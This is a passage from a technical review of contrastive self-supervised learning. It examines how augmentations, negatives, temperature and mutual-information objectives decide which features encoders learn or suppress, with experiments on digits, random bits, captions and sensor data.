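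A larger version had heads for colour, rotation and texture, and a classifier could use the heads' features separately or together. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, accuracy was 38.5% with the head that is invariant to all three, 42.9% with the colour head added and 45.9% with every head. On flowers, with ten labelled examples per species, accuracy was 77.6%, 79.5% and 81.9%. An ordinary MoCo network with the same augmentations and extra heads reached 43.4% on iNaturalist and 80.5% on flowers, so the method itself added 2.5 and 1.4 points.

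Keeping more features can make a classifier rely on spurious ones again. Adding the texture head to the head that ignores all three raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 78.5% to 80.3% but lowered it on corrupted ones from 48.0% to 44.1%. Xiao and colleagues explain that the classifier tends to use texture when it is available. An encoder that isn't tied to one set of views therefore leaves the classifier to select features, and it may select spurious ones.

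The same trade-off exists in music. Shifting the pitch should help a model recognise a genre in any key but would hide the key itself. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the remedy to this setting. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) warns more generally that strong augmentations can remove fine detail that some tasks need.

### The same crops on a different corpus

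An augmentation's effect also depends on the images it is applied to. Two crops of a living room may show a chair and a table, and contrastive training then pulls the representations of chairs and tables together. Two crops of an ImageNet photograph seldom show different objects, because most of those photographs show a single object near the centre. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that much of the success of contrastive training comes from this property of ImageNet.

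They trained one MoCo v2 encoder on 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes and another on 118,000 single objects cropped from such photographs. They then tested both encoders on whole pictures and on single cropped objects from Pascal, another photograph collection. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Training pictures | Whole test pictures | Cut-out test objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
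| Whole scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Cut-out objects | 59.6 | 75.3 |

Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that the first encoder did better on whole pictures partly because it could use backgrounds and other objects that usually accompany the target, cues that are lost when the object is cut out. However, each encoder did best on the kind of picture it was trained on, which could explain the same pattern. To check this, they tested the encoders on whole photographs containing a chair or a table but not both. The encoder trained on cut-out objects was still ahead, but only by 74.9 to 73.6.

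Cutting out objects relies on boxes that people drew, so Purushwalkam and Gupta looked for better pairs in video. They tracked image regions automatically from frame to frame and used two sightings of a region as an additional kind of positive pair. Compared with ordinary training on frames from the same video collection, the score on cut-out objects rose from 70.9 to 75.9, and on whole pictures from 61.8 to 66.5. (A similar argument, that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, comes up in a later section.)

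### Predicting which tasks survive

If the views decide what an encoder learns, it should be possible to work out from the views which later tasks will succeed. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, do this for an objective that maximises agreement between views while keeping the encoder's $r$ outputs uncorrelated and equally variable. For any function $f$ of a view, they define

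$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)}=x\right]$$

which is the average value of $f$ in the second view when the first view is $x$. Some functions $\psi_j$ come out of this averaging unchanged except for a factor $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1. The factor measures how stable the feature is from one view to the other. Luthra and colleagues prove that the best encoder keeps the $r$ features with the largest factors. For a task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1, let $\eta(x)$ be the average label of items that produce the view $x$. The amount of the task that survives is then

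$$B_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \langle \eta,\psi_j\rangle^2$$

where each term measures how closely the label follows one of the features kept.

For example, suppose each picture has one of two backgrounds and one of two types of bird, with all combinations equally common. Augmentation replaces the background with a random one in 10% of views, and makes the bird's apparent type random in 40% by hiding the bird. The factor is $0.9^2=0.81$ for the background and $0.6^2=0.36$ for the bird, so an encoder with one output keeps the background. If augmentation replaces the background in 70% of views instead, the background's factor falls to $0.3^2=0.09$, and the encoder keeps the bird under the same objective.

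Luthra and colleagues also analyse an objective that penalises correlated outputs, as VICReg and Barlow Twins do, and one in which the encoder predicts the other view's vector, as in BYOL. In idealised form, both select the same features as the original objective. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that the objective matters little, but it assumes perfect optimisation with unlimited data and does not cover InfoNCE.

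They tested the theory on CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling. For three encoders pretrained on ImageNet, they compared how well each attribute could be recovered from all the features and from only the most stable directions. The median difference was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they estimated those directions within the trained encoders' own features, so the test doesn't show that what the encoders would learn could have been predicted from the augmentations alone.

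### More captioned data that did not help

The digits and the rotation angles suggest that sharing a feature is not enough, and an experiment with audio makes the point on a larger corpus. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy added a large set of speech recordings to the training data of a model that matches sounds with text. Accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. Tonmoy then trained the model further on different corpora:

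| Further training | Clips | Emotion | Keywords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 21.1% | 89.4% |
| Actors repeating twelve sentences in six emotions | 7,442 | 50.8% | 84.5% |
| Varied clips with captions that mention vocal emotion | 29,428 | 21.0% | 92.9% |
| The same varied clips, captions reduced to tone of voice | 29,428 | 31.0% | 90.3% |

The varied clips had captions such as "a man yelling and ducks in the background". The emotion was in both the sound and the caption, but a detail like the ducks was usually enough to identify the right caption. The actors' recordings had only 374 distinct captions, and many clips shared the same words, so the encoder needed the tone of voice to tell them apart.

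The last row is the most informative because the audio did not change. Tonmoy replaced 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice, and emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points over a matched control, averaged over three runs. Grouping clips with similar scenes in the same batch, with the original captions, did not help. Tonmoy's explanation is that an encoder learns an attribute only if it needs that attribute to rule out the wrong candidates. The gain would also follow from the InfoMin principle, since the new captions no longer shared information about the scene with the audio.

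Sixteen captions are close to class labels, so training on the new captions was close to supervised training. The emotion test also used actors speaking fixed sentences, much like the corpus that worked best. On a test with improvised speech, the new captions improved accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Positive pairs from longer histories

The effect of a rule for choosing pairs can also change as a corpus grows. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, studied home-sensor records of movement, sleep and other behaviour, covering up to 2.7 years, from 57 people living alone and 44 shared households. Any two observations of one person can form a positive pair. In a short record the two are days apart, but in a long one they may be a year apart, and then they have the person's identity in common but little about the person's condition at the time.

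Mahmood and colleagues measured what the encoder kept about a person's current condition by how much its output improved a prediction of the person's next few days over a prediction from that person's average behaviour alone. They first kept the length of the record fixed and changed only the time between paired observations. With one positive per anchor, increasing that time from 2 to 128 days removed 83% of this information for people living alone and 89% for households. At the widest spacing they tried, the trained encoder provided less than 10% of the information that an untrained encoder does. In phone data from 199 other people, the effect was small but in the same direction in all five training runs.

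Keeping the pairs close together only partly solved the problem. For people living alone, the information still fell from 0.141 to 0.094 nats per predicted quantity as the record grew from 30 days to its full length. Observations more than 180 days apart became more alike even though training never paired them. The negatives had all come from other people, so training did not require the encoder to distinguish a person's good months from their bad ones. When Mahmood and colleagues added other observations of the same person as negatives, the figure returned to 0.145–0.147, and the encoder still identified people well. The phone records were too short to test this second effect.

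### What the other two positions can accept

People who expect agreement between views to remove shortcuts can accept most of this. The multi-view assumption is already a claim about views, and the InfoMin principle describes how to choose views that satisfy it. They can also answer part of the objection about unknown tasks, since a caption can leave out a watermark that its writer never noticed. But they can't accept that the objective is irrelevant, because Federici and colleagues' penalty on unshared information removed most of what the encoder had stored about each image, even though the views stayed the same.

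Critics who expect training to stop at the easiest shared feature can accept that better views remove a known shortcut, as when digit error fell from 88.2% to 16.8% after the background was removed from what the views shared. But they reject the claim that an encoder keeps everything the views share, and the digits, rotation angles and emotional captions all support them. They can also argue that view design only works against cues people know about. A camera trace that nobody has noticed will usually stay in both crops.

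The disagreement is partly about what counts as the objective and what counts as data. Mahmood and colleagues describe their same-person negatives as a change to the objective, although they changed which observations the loss compares. If the choice of negatives counts as data, the third position is much stronger, because it then covers the audio result and Robinson and colleagues' theorem about features held constant within a batch.

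Even on that broad reading, the objective matters in practice. Leaving out colour distortion lowered SimCLR's accuracy by more than twice as much as it lowered BYOL's.

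## Does higher mutual information mean fewer shortcuts?

An encoder whose outputs for two views share more information than another's is not necessarily less prone to shortcuts, because mutual information does not depend on what the information is about or how the encoder arranges it. The advice to maximise mutual information between views, taken literally, wrongly implies otherwise.

### Invertible changes and interchangeable bits

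No processing of a variable can increase its mutual information with another variable. Statisticians call this the data processing inequality. An invertible function can't decrease it either, because its inverse recovers the original variable. For invertible encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$, therefore,

$$I(g_1(v_1);g_2(v_2)) = I(v_1;v_2)$$

Suppose both views of a picture show the type of bird, $b$, and the background, $k$. Each is −1 or +1, and all four combinations are equally common. One encoder outputs $(b, k)$ and another outputs $(bk, k)$. Multiplying the second encoder's two outputs recovers $b$, so no information is lost, and the mutual information is 2 bits for either encoder. A linear probe can predict the bird type perfectly from the first encoder's output. Predicting it from the second's requires an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute, so the probe gets at least one of the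 four combinations wrong and its worst-group accuracy is 0%, even when its training data are balanced.

The measure also counts all bits equally. Take the earlier example of eight shapes and sixteen watermarks, but suppose that both views now show the watermark as well as the shape:

| What the encoder keeps | Mutual information | Shape available | Watermark available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 3 bits | Yes | No |
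| Watermark | 4 bits | No | Yes |
| Both | 7 bits | Yes | Yes |

Raising the mutual information from 3 bits to 4 replaces the shape, which is the useful feature, with the watermark, which is the shortcut. Raising it from 3 bits to 7 adds the watermark and keeps the shape. Only the maximum guarantees that the representation encodes the shape. Maximising mutual information can therefore at best remedy feature suppression. It does not prevent spurious reliance, because a later classifier can still use the watermark.

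### Same information, different accuracy

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen et al., 2019) tested how closely mutual information tracks representation quality. The two views were the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, and a linear probe was trained to classify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels classifies about 85% of digits correctly, and a small supervised network about 94%.

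The first encoders were invertible whatever their weights, so the true mutual information stayed constant throughout training. The InfoNCE estimate and the probe's accuracy still rose. The improvement must therefore have come from the estimator, which gives higher values when the information is in a form that its simple scoring function can use.

The researchers then trained a network of the same kind to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognise. The classifier's accuracy on the network's output started close to its accuracy on the raw pixels and then fell below it, while the mutual information stayed at its maximum. The researchers also suggest a thought experiment in which a linear classifier is given the compressed bits of a PNG file. The file contains every pixel of the image, but the classifier would probably do worse on those bits than on the pixels.

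A more accurate estimate did not help either. InfoNCE and similar bounds use a critic, a function that scores how well two representations match, and a more flexible critic can bring the bound closer to the true value. With a bound called NWJ, a small network that received both representations together gave the highest estimate, but the resulting encoder barely beat raw pixels. A critic with just one learned matrix gave the lowest estimate and the best encoder. (With InfoNCE, all the critics came close to the log N ceiling, so their estimates hardly differed.)

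In a further experiment, Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected encoder until their mutual information estimates matched, at either 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoder was clearly more accurate, although both reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels. The experiments on critics and encoder types gave similar results on small colour photographs. However, equal or higher estimates don't imply equal or higher true mutual information, so the experiments with invertible networks provide the cleanest evidence.

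One of these experiments came close to testing a shared nuisance, though none included a misleading cue that predicted the label. The researchers added the same faint random noise to both halves of each digit. An encoder that maximised the true mutual information would have to keep this noise, just as it would have to keep a watermark. Their encoder initially almost copied its input, then became steadily harder to invert during training, while accuracy rose. They infer that it suppressed much of the noise. Training therefore seems to have improved the representation by departing from the stated objective, though the encoder might not suppress a conspicuous watermark in the same way.

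### What a 20-bit estimate would need

Even someone who wanted the maximum could not easily check for it. An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log N, so an estimate of 20 bits needs at least $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, candidates. That is 64 times as many as SimCLR's largest batch provides. To see how close the estimate could get, suppose two views share a random 20-bit code and nothing else, and the critic is ideal:

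| Candidates | Ceiling | Expected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,383 | 14.0 bits | 13.98 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 bits | 19.2 bits |
| 8,388,608 | 23.0 bits | 19.9 bits |

Other bounds run into a related problem. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, which underlies several estimators, is

$$I(v_1;v_2) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}[e^{T}]$$

where $T$ is the critic's score. The second average can depend almost entirely on random pairs that happen to get a very high score. If such pairs turn up once in $N$ draws, a sample of $N$ misses them at least a quarter of the time. A bound that must hold for every distribution has to allow for these unseen pairs.

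McAllester and Stratos make this precise in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a method gives a lower bound that is valid for every distribution with 99% confidence, then with $N \ge 50$ samples that bound will be at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats, with probability at least 96%. By this formula, a bound of 20 bits requires only about 85 samples, but a bound of 200 bits, which two crops of a photograph could easily share, requires about $10^{29}$. They suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating mutual information by subtracting one estimated entropy from another. The result is neither a lower nor an upper bound, but it can be realistic when the mutual information is large.

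Estimators that avoid the log N ceiling tend to be unstable. Poole and colleagues found high variance in the NWJ bound. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that the variance of some estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators fail basic consistency checks, such as the requirement that the estimate double for two independent copies of the same data.

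Raising the ceiling seems to matter little for accuracy in any case. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet with different batch sizes. These are their linear-probe results with a three-layer projection head, to which the table adds the ceiling for each batch size:

| Photographs per batch | Ceiling | 100 passes through the data | 800 passes |
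| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 10 bits | 66.6% | 71.0% |
| 1,024 | 11 bits | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| 2,048 | 12 bits | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Raising the ceiling on the mutual-information estimate by two bits added at most 0.3 points of ImageNet accuracy, while longer training added more than 4. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate for each batch size, and ImageNet accuracy measures shortcut learning only indirectly. Still, raising the ceiling should have helped more if the size of the estimate were what mattered.

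### Alignment and uniformity

One response is to describe contrastive training by the geometry of its output. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, use two quantities for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

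Here $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one item, $x$ and $y$ are independent samples, and all output vectors have length one. Low values mean that the vectors for two views of the same item agree and that the vectors overall spread evenly over the sphere. The theorems of Robinson and colleagues and of von Kügelgen and colleagues have the same two requirements. Wang and Isola found that training directly on these two quantities worked at least as well as training on the contrastive loss.

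Mutual information has a similar split. For representations $U$ and $V$ of two views,

$$I(U;V) = H(U) - H(U \mid V)$$

Spreading the vectors out raises the first entropy, and aligning partners lowers the second. Chen, Luo and Li point out that mutual information weights these two terms equally, while contrastive losses can weight them differently, with the temperature controlling the balance. They also tried other target distributions, such as a Gaussian or an even spread over a cube. Accuracy was about the same with a deep enough projection head, so the sphere does not seem essential.

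Unlike mutual information, these measures depend on distances between vectors. Two views that differ by a slight change of colour would have very different PNG files, so an encoder that output the compressed bits would score badly on alignment. But good alignment and uniformity don't rule out every unhelpful arrangement. When both views show exactly the same bird and background, $(b,k)$ and $(bk,k)$ score equally well on both measures once scaled to length one. An encoder that outputs only an item's hue can also score as well as one that outputs only its orientation, as in the earlier example on a circle. Geometry helps explain why contrastive representations are usable, but it does not favour the intended feature over a shortcut.

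Another approach is to count only the information that a given kind of classifier can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines such a measure, which processing the data can increase. For a logistic classifier, $(b,k)$ contains 1 usable bit about the bird and $(bk,k)$ contains none. The measure reflects what the re-encoding lost, but it requires specifying the bird as the target. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) instead replaces the divergence inside mutual information with one based on distances, partly because a tight bound on mutual information needs exponentially many samples.

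### Whether to compress

Defenders of mutual information can reply that the objective was always meant to work together with the architecture and the views. Hjelm and colleagues had already reported that Deep InfoMax learned much more useful representations when its objective accounted for where things are in an image. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that maximizing mutual information may be a good objective but is clearly not sufficient.

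Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, review the information-theoretic work and accept much of the criticism. They attribute the success of these methods more to the architecture and the estimator than to the objective. They also object that maximising information retains information irrelevant to the label. Yet they think contrastive encoders discard such information in practice, and offer an explanation.

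Their explanation uses the same split into $H(U)$ and $H(U \mid V)$. In supervised learning the label is fixed, so the model can improve only by predicting it better. In self-supervised learning the encoder also produces the target, so training can make the target easier to predict. The encoder can do this by varying its output less in directions that the partner's vector does not predict, such as those that augmentation disturbs. That would remove a watermark found in only one view, but not one found in both. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the digit experiment of Federici and colleagues, maximising the information between views removed hardly any information about the image.

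Whether this compression is desirable depends on the multi-view assumption. If everything the task needs is in both views, discarding the rest is harmless. If not, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun recommend the opposite, which is to add terms that preserve each image's own information:

$$\text{maximise}\quad I(v_1;z_1) + I(v_2;z_2) + \beta\, I(z_1;z_2)$$

Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun cite experiments in which extra terms of this kind improved SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins on several tasks. But the first two terms reward keeping a watermark as much as keeping the object, even if the watermark appears in only one view, so they preserve both useful details and shortcuts that are found in only one view. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun expect the multi-view assumption to become less reliable as people use one model for more tasks. They consider separating relevant from irrelevant information without that assumption one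 of the field's main unsolved problems.

### Newer versions of the account

Recent work uses mutual information more to explain how methods are built than to predict what they learn. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025) derives two families of methods from the Donsker–Varadhan bound. SimCLR and Barlow Twins update one encoder for both views, while BYOL and SimSiam hold one branch fixed and update the other. BYOL and SimSiam have no explicit version of the bound's second term, and Sabby and colleagues argue that the small network that predicts one view's vector from the other's stands in for it. They call their assumptions idealised because one of them, concavity in the encoder's weights, does not hold in general for deep networks.

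If this account is right, mutual information is less useful for predicting shortcuts. SimCLR and BYOL would both approximately maximise it, yet SimCLR depends far more on colour distortion than BYOL. The difference would have to come from how each method approximates the bound. *SMI* (2026) is further from literal maximisation. Its loss uses a transformation inspired by the mutual information of Gaussian variables, which is easier to compute than an estimate of mutual information for images.

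Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also treat mutual information alone as insufficient. In their account, CLIP learns a score for every image-caption pair, the same log ratio that Tosh and colleagues derived as the best score. The average of this score over true pairs is the mutual information, but the full set of scores also specifies which captions go with which images. They prove that CLIP's two encoders can approximate any such relationship between two modalities, given large enough networks. Encoders that reproduced every score exactly could not have suppressed a feature that affects the scores. The proof deliberately leaves out limited data and optimisation, which are the conditions under which encoders can learn an easy feature instead of a harder one.

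The result also fails for three or more modalities if training compares them only in pairs, as is common. Suppose the first two modalities each contain an independent random bit and the third contains their exclusive-or. No two of them share any information, but any two together determine the third. Stuart and Wolf propose a modified score that can represent such relationships.

### Maximising less information

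The choice of negatives shows why the literal advice can be wrong. In their work on speech, van den Oord and colleagues found it more effective to take negatives from the same speaker as the anchor, as Tschannen and colleagues note. If every stretch of speech reveals its speaker $s$, then

$$I(v_1;v_2) = H(s) + I(v_1;v_2 \mid s)$$

With 100 equally common speakers, the first term is 6.6 bits. An encoder can capture those bits by recognising voices, but only if some negatives come from other speakers. When all candidates come from the same speaker, the encoder can learn only from the second term, so the better training task has less information to capture.

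Using samples that aren't drawn independently also breaks the link between InfoNCE and mutual information, because the proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound requires independence. Tschannen and colleagues prove that without independence, the estimate is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound. In their simulation, all pairs in a batch shared a random component. The true mutual information was 0.02 nats, but the mutual information within any one batch was 0.83 nats, and the estimates exceeded the true value.

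To counter a known shortcut, it is therefore better to maximise the mutual information that remains when the shortcut is held fixed than to maximise mutual information as a whole. This requires someone to identify the shortcut and group the data by it, for example by speaker or hospital. If nobody has identified it, maximising mutual information can at most keep the useful feature alongside the shortcut, and a later classifier still needs data in which the two do not always occur together.

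## When a shortcut and a useful feature are both shared, are both learned?

An encoder that maximised mutual information would keep both a shortcut and a useful feature whenever the two views share them. Researchers check what trained encoders keep by building images that contain known signals and testing for each signal separately. In most of these experiments, learning the easy signal made the encoder learn the others less well. The size of this effect depended on the strength of the easy signal, the temperature and the size of the network.

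### Digits over photographs

Chen, Luo and Li overlaid nine copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph, at fixed positions, and then applied SimCLR's usual augmentations. Most views therefore show both the digit and some of the object. They varied the number of different digit drawings in the training set. With only a few drawings, many photographs in a batch have the same one, so the digit does little to identify the other view of the same photograph, whereas with thousands, hardly any two photographs in a batch share a drawing.

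As the number of drawings grew, linear probes became better at identifying the digit and much worse at identifying the object. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference to this trade-off. Supervised networks trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels recognised the objects about equally well however many drawings there were, so the digits had not hidden the objects. This comparison is only a check on the pictures, because the digits did not help to predict the labels and supervised training therefore did not favour learning them.

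### Two digits of unequal size

A second experiment placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other was between 20 and 80. After pretraining with random crops, Chen, Luo and Li trained a linear classifier for each size of digit. The table shows accuracy on the small digit:

| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 |
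| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 70 pixels | 99.1% | 19.8% | 74.5% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network reaches about 17%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR ended up learning almost nothing about the small digit. The lower temperature delayed the drop in accuracy on the small digit but did not prevent it. Accuracy on the other digit stayed at or above 97.7% at both temperatures.

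The classifiers worked on images with a single digit, and the encoder still could not represent a small one well. It had not learned to recognise digits of that size, because the larger digit had been enough to match the views during training.

The views also shared the larger digit more reliably, because random crops often miss a small digit but nearly always include part of a large one. This cannot be the whole explanation, since SimCLR learned the small digit almost perfectly when both digits were small. But the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of being shared more reliably.

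The supervised networks presumably had labels for both digits. Their results show that the architecture can represent both, but not whether a supervised network would learn a small digit that is not included in its labels.

In a related experiment with digits of equal size, SimCLR's accuracy stayed near 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas and was 96.4% with sixteen placed at random. This doesn't establish that contrastive training can learn many shared objects at once. Digits of equal size all require the same skills to recognise, so an encoder that used only one digit for matching could still learn to recognise the others. The classifiers also worked on images with a single digit again, so their accuracy doesn't show that the encoder represented all eight digits in a crowded image.

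### A few random bits

The third experiment used a very simple competing signal, a random binary number. Chen, Luo and Li stored a number for each image in extra channels alongside its colour channels. All the pixels in an extra channel have the same value, and the augmentations do not change these channels, so both views contain the same number.

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell quickly once the images contained a few such bits. It also fell on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With fewer than 15 bits, the CIFAR-10 encoder already ignored the colour channels completely. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and MoCo's stored negatives did not prevent this. A lower temperature helped slightly but also reduced accuracy on images without the added bits.

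BYOL had the same problem in a preliminary test, even though it depends much less than SimCLR on colour distortion. Its advantage may hold for cues like colour, which vary somewhat between crops, but not for a signal that is identical in both views.

Chen, Luo and Li attribute the failure to how quickly the loss stops improving. They trained networks on images of random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads vectors apart. This part levelled off after a few bits, and each further bit required a batch about twice as large. Thirty bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. Their explanation agrees with the earlier calculation for random codes.

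The random bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network of the same size that compresses each image into a short, noisy code and reconstructs the image from it. A likely reason is that its loss depends on every pixel. The random number contains no information about the digit's strokes, so an autoencoder that represented only the number would reconstruct the digit badly. The comparison shows that the digits can still be learned when the extra channels are present. It is weaker evidence that reconstruction solves the problem in general, since a masked autoencoder did about as badly as SimCLR on Waterbirds.

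### Wider networks and larger outputs

Xue and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction that a larger output can bring back a suppressed feature, using the same kind of images with random bits. For handwritten digits, they varied the output size of a five-layer network. Adding random bits reduced accuracy when the output size was fixed, and enlarging the output generally improved accuracy when the number of bits was fixed.

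With a 15-bit number, however, a larger output did not solve the problem. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 values, so in a dataset of 60,000 digits each image shares its number with only one or two others on average. This is close to the case in the paper's other theorem, where every image has its own irrelevant feature and no output size is large enough.

They also trained networks of different widths on photographs, with two random bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. A wider network has a larger output. The table gives accuracy on the finer of two sets of labels:

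| Network width | CIFAR-10, two random bits | CIFAR-100, one random bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 34.4% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 72.0% | 34.1% |
| 128 | 76.7% | 38.5% |

Reduced suppression probably doesn't explain all of these gains. Widening a network also increases its capacity in other ways, and a network of width 4 would do badly even on ordinary photographs. Also, a code of one or two bits removes little of the contrastive loss. With 1,024 candidates, an encoder that reads only a one-bit code still has a loss of about 6.2 nats, compared with 6.9 for guessing, so learning features of the photograph can still reduce the loss substantially. The experiment with handwritten digits is better evidence for the theorem because it varied the output itself.

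### Colour, shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues studied features that people can see, using images based on those of Hermann and Lampinen. The 100,000 images cover every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained SimCLR with random crops but without colour distortion, so that both views of an image kept the same colour.

At a high temperature, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature or choosing harder negatives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Colour, which the high-temperature encoders favoured, was also the easiest feature to read from an untrained encoder.

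A calculation shows why temperature matters so much here. Suppose that the views always agree on all three features and that the encoder has 128 outputs. With batches of 512 images, as in these experiments, each anchor has 1,023 candidates. The lowest losses are then roughly:

| What the encoder represents | Loss at temperature 0.5 | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (guessing) | 6.93 nats | 6.93 nats |
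| Colour only | 5.31 nats | 4.64 nats |
| Colour, shape and texture | 4.96 nats | 0.62 nats |

At a temperature of 0.5, colour reduces the loss by 1.62 nats, and adding shape and texture reduces it by only another 0.35. At 0.1, colour reduces it by 2.29 nats, and adding shape and texture reduces it by another 4.02. Learning shape and texture therefore lowers the loss much more at the low temperature. This does not explain why colour got worse, because an encoder that represents all three features has the lowest loss at either temperature. Robinson and colleagues explain the decline in colour with their theorem about features held constant within a batch, since the hardest negatives tend to have the anchor's colour.

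Robinson and colleagues also compared 33 of these encoders and found that those with a lower InfoNCE loss were better on colour and worse on shape and texture. This loss is therefore a poor guide for choosing among encoders. It does not follow that an encoder gets worse at shape as its own loss falls, because many of the encoders had not trained to minimise the loss used in the comparison. They had trained with different temperatures and different selections of negatives, but Robinson and colleagues measured all their losses at a temperature of 0.5.

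The same pattern appeared with photographs of objects overlaid with nine copies of a digit. Lower loss was associated with better digit recognition and worse object recognition, although this comparison had only seven encoders, one for each setting. When the temperature was high enough, contrastive training made the encoder worse for recognising objects than it had been before training, as measured by a linear classifier's accuracy.

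### Number codes on images and captions

In all these experiments, both views were images. Captions might filter out more, since they leave out most of what a photograph shows. Bleeker and colleagues tested what happens when the caption contains the shortcut too. They overlaid a unique number, such as 101992, on each image in handwritten digits and added the same digits to the end of all five of its captions.

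They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller image-caption model, from scratch. They then tested how well each model found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The recall sum adds the percentages of searches with a correct result in the top one, top five and top ten, in both directions, so the maximum is 600. The table gives recall sums on two datasets, always tested without codes. It also gives scores for guessing, assuming the usual test sets of 1,000 images for Flickr30k and 5,000 for MS-COCO.

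| Model and dataset | Trained without codes | Trained with codes | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 3 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 3 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 0.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

VSE++ did no better than guessing. CLIP kept some of its ability, but training on the codes left it worse than before any fine-tuning. Its score on Flickr30k fell by 107 points, much more than the standard deviation of about 12 points across the three training runs. Both models got a perfect score when the test pairs also had codes.

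Shorter codes, which some pairs shared by chance, did less damage. A code that was the same for every pair did no damage to CLIP.

Bleeker and colleagues conclude that the models suppressed the original content. Their evidence is less direct than that from the linear-probe experiments. Retrieval compares the image's vector with the caption's, so it fails if the two encoders represent the content differently, even if both vectors still contain it. A probe on each encoder could show whether they do. Either way, the content no longer helped with the task the models were trained on.

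In a further control, only the images or only the captions had codes. CLIP's scores did not fall, but VSE++'s scores fell slightly when the codes were on the captions, mainly on MS-COCO.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. People who expect agreement between views to remove shortcuts can point out that an unshared code is useless for matching, and that training on it did almost no harm, as their theory predicts. Critics of contrastive training can rule out the trivial explanation that the collapse happened because the digits covered important parts of the image or confused the text encoder, since codes on only one side would then have lowered the scores too. The damage therefore came from the codes matching, even though both views still shared the original content.

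However, the control only partly supports the first group, because a good retrieval score doesn't show that the encoder discarded the unshared code. The codes were also random, unlike a hospital tag that correlates with the diagnosis.

### How artificial the shortcuts are

Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. The random bits and number codes are especially artificial because they are identical in both views and augmentation cannot change them. Bleeker and colleagues added their codes after augmentation so that augmentation would not remove them. Robinson and colleagues left out colour distortion, the usual safeguard against matching by colour. A defender of contrastive training can fairly object that these experiments test it with its safeguards removed.

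This objection is weaker for two of the experiments, because their digits were not identical in both views. The digits laid over photographs went through SimCLR's full set of augmentations, and the two digits of unequal size went through random crops. Both experiments still showed strong suppression. However, the digits were high-contrast shapes, and augmentations designed to preserve objects will also preserve digits.

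Natural cues are usually less reliable than a code and usually do less damage. Without colour distortion, for example, SimCLR lost about a third of its ImageNet accuracy but stayed far above chance. The experiments with codes therefore show how severe suppression can be, but its usual effect is probably smaller.

The added signals were also unrelated to the content, unlike the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so these experiments test for suppression and provide little evidence about spurious reliance.

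### Tests on natural captions, cells and sounds

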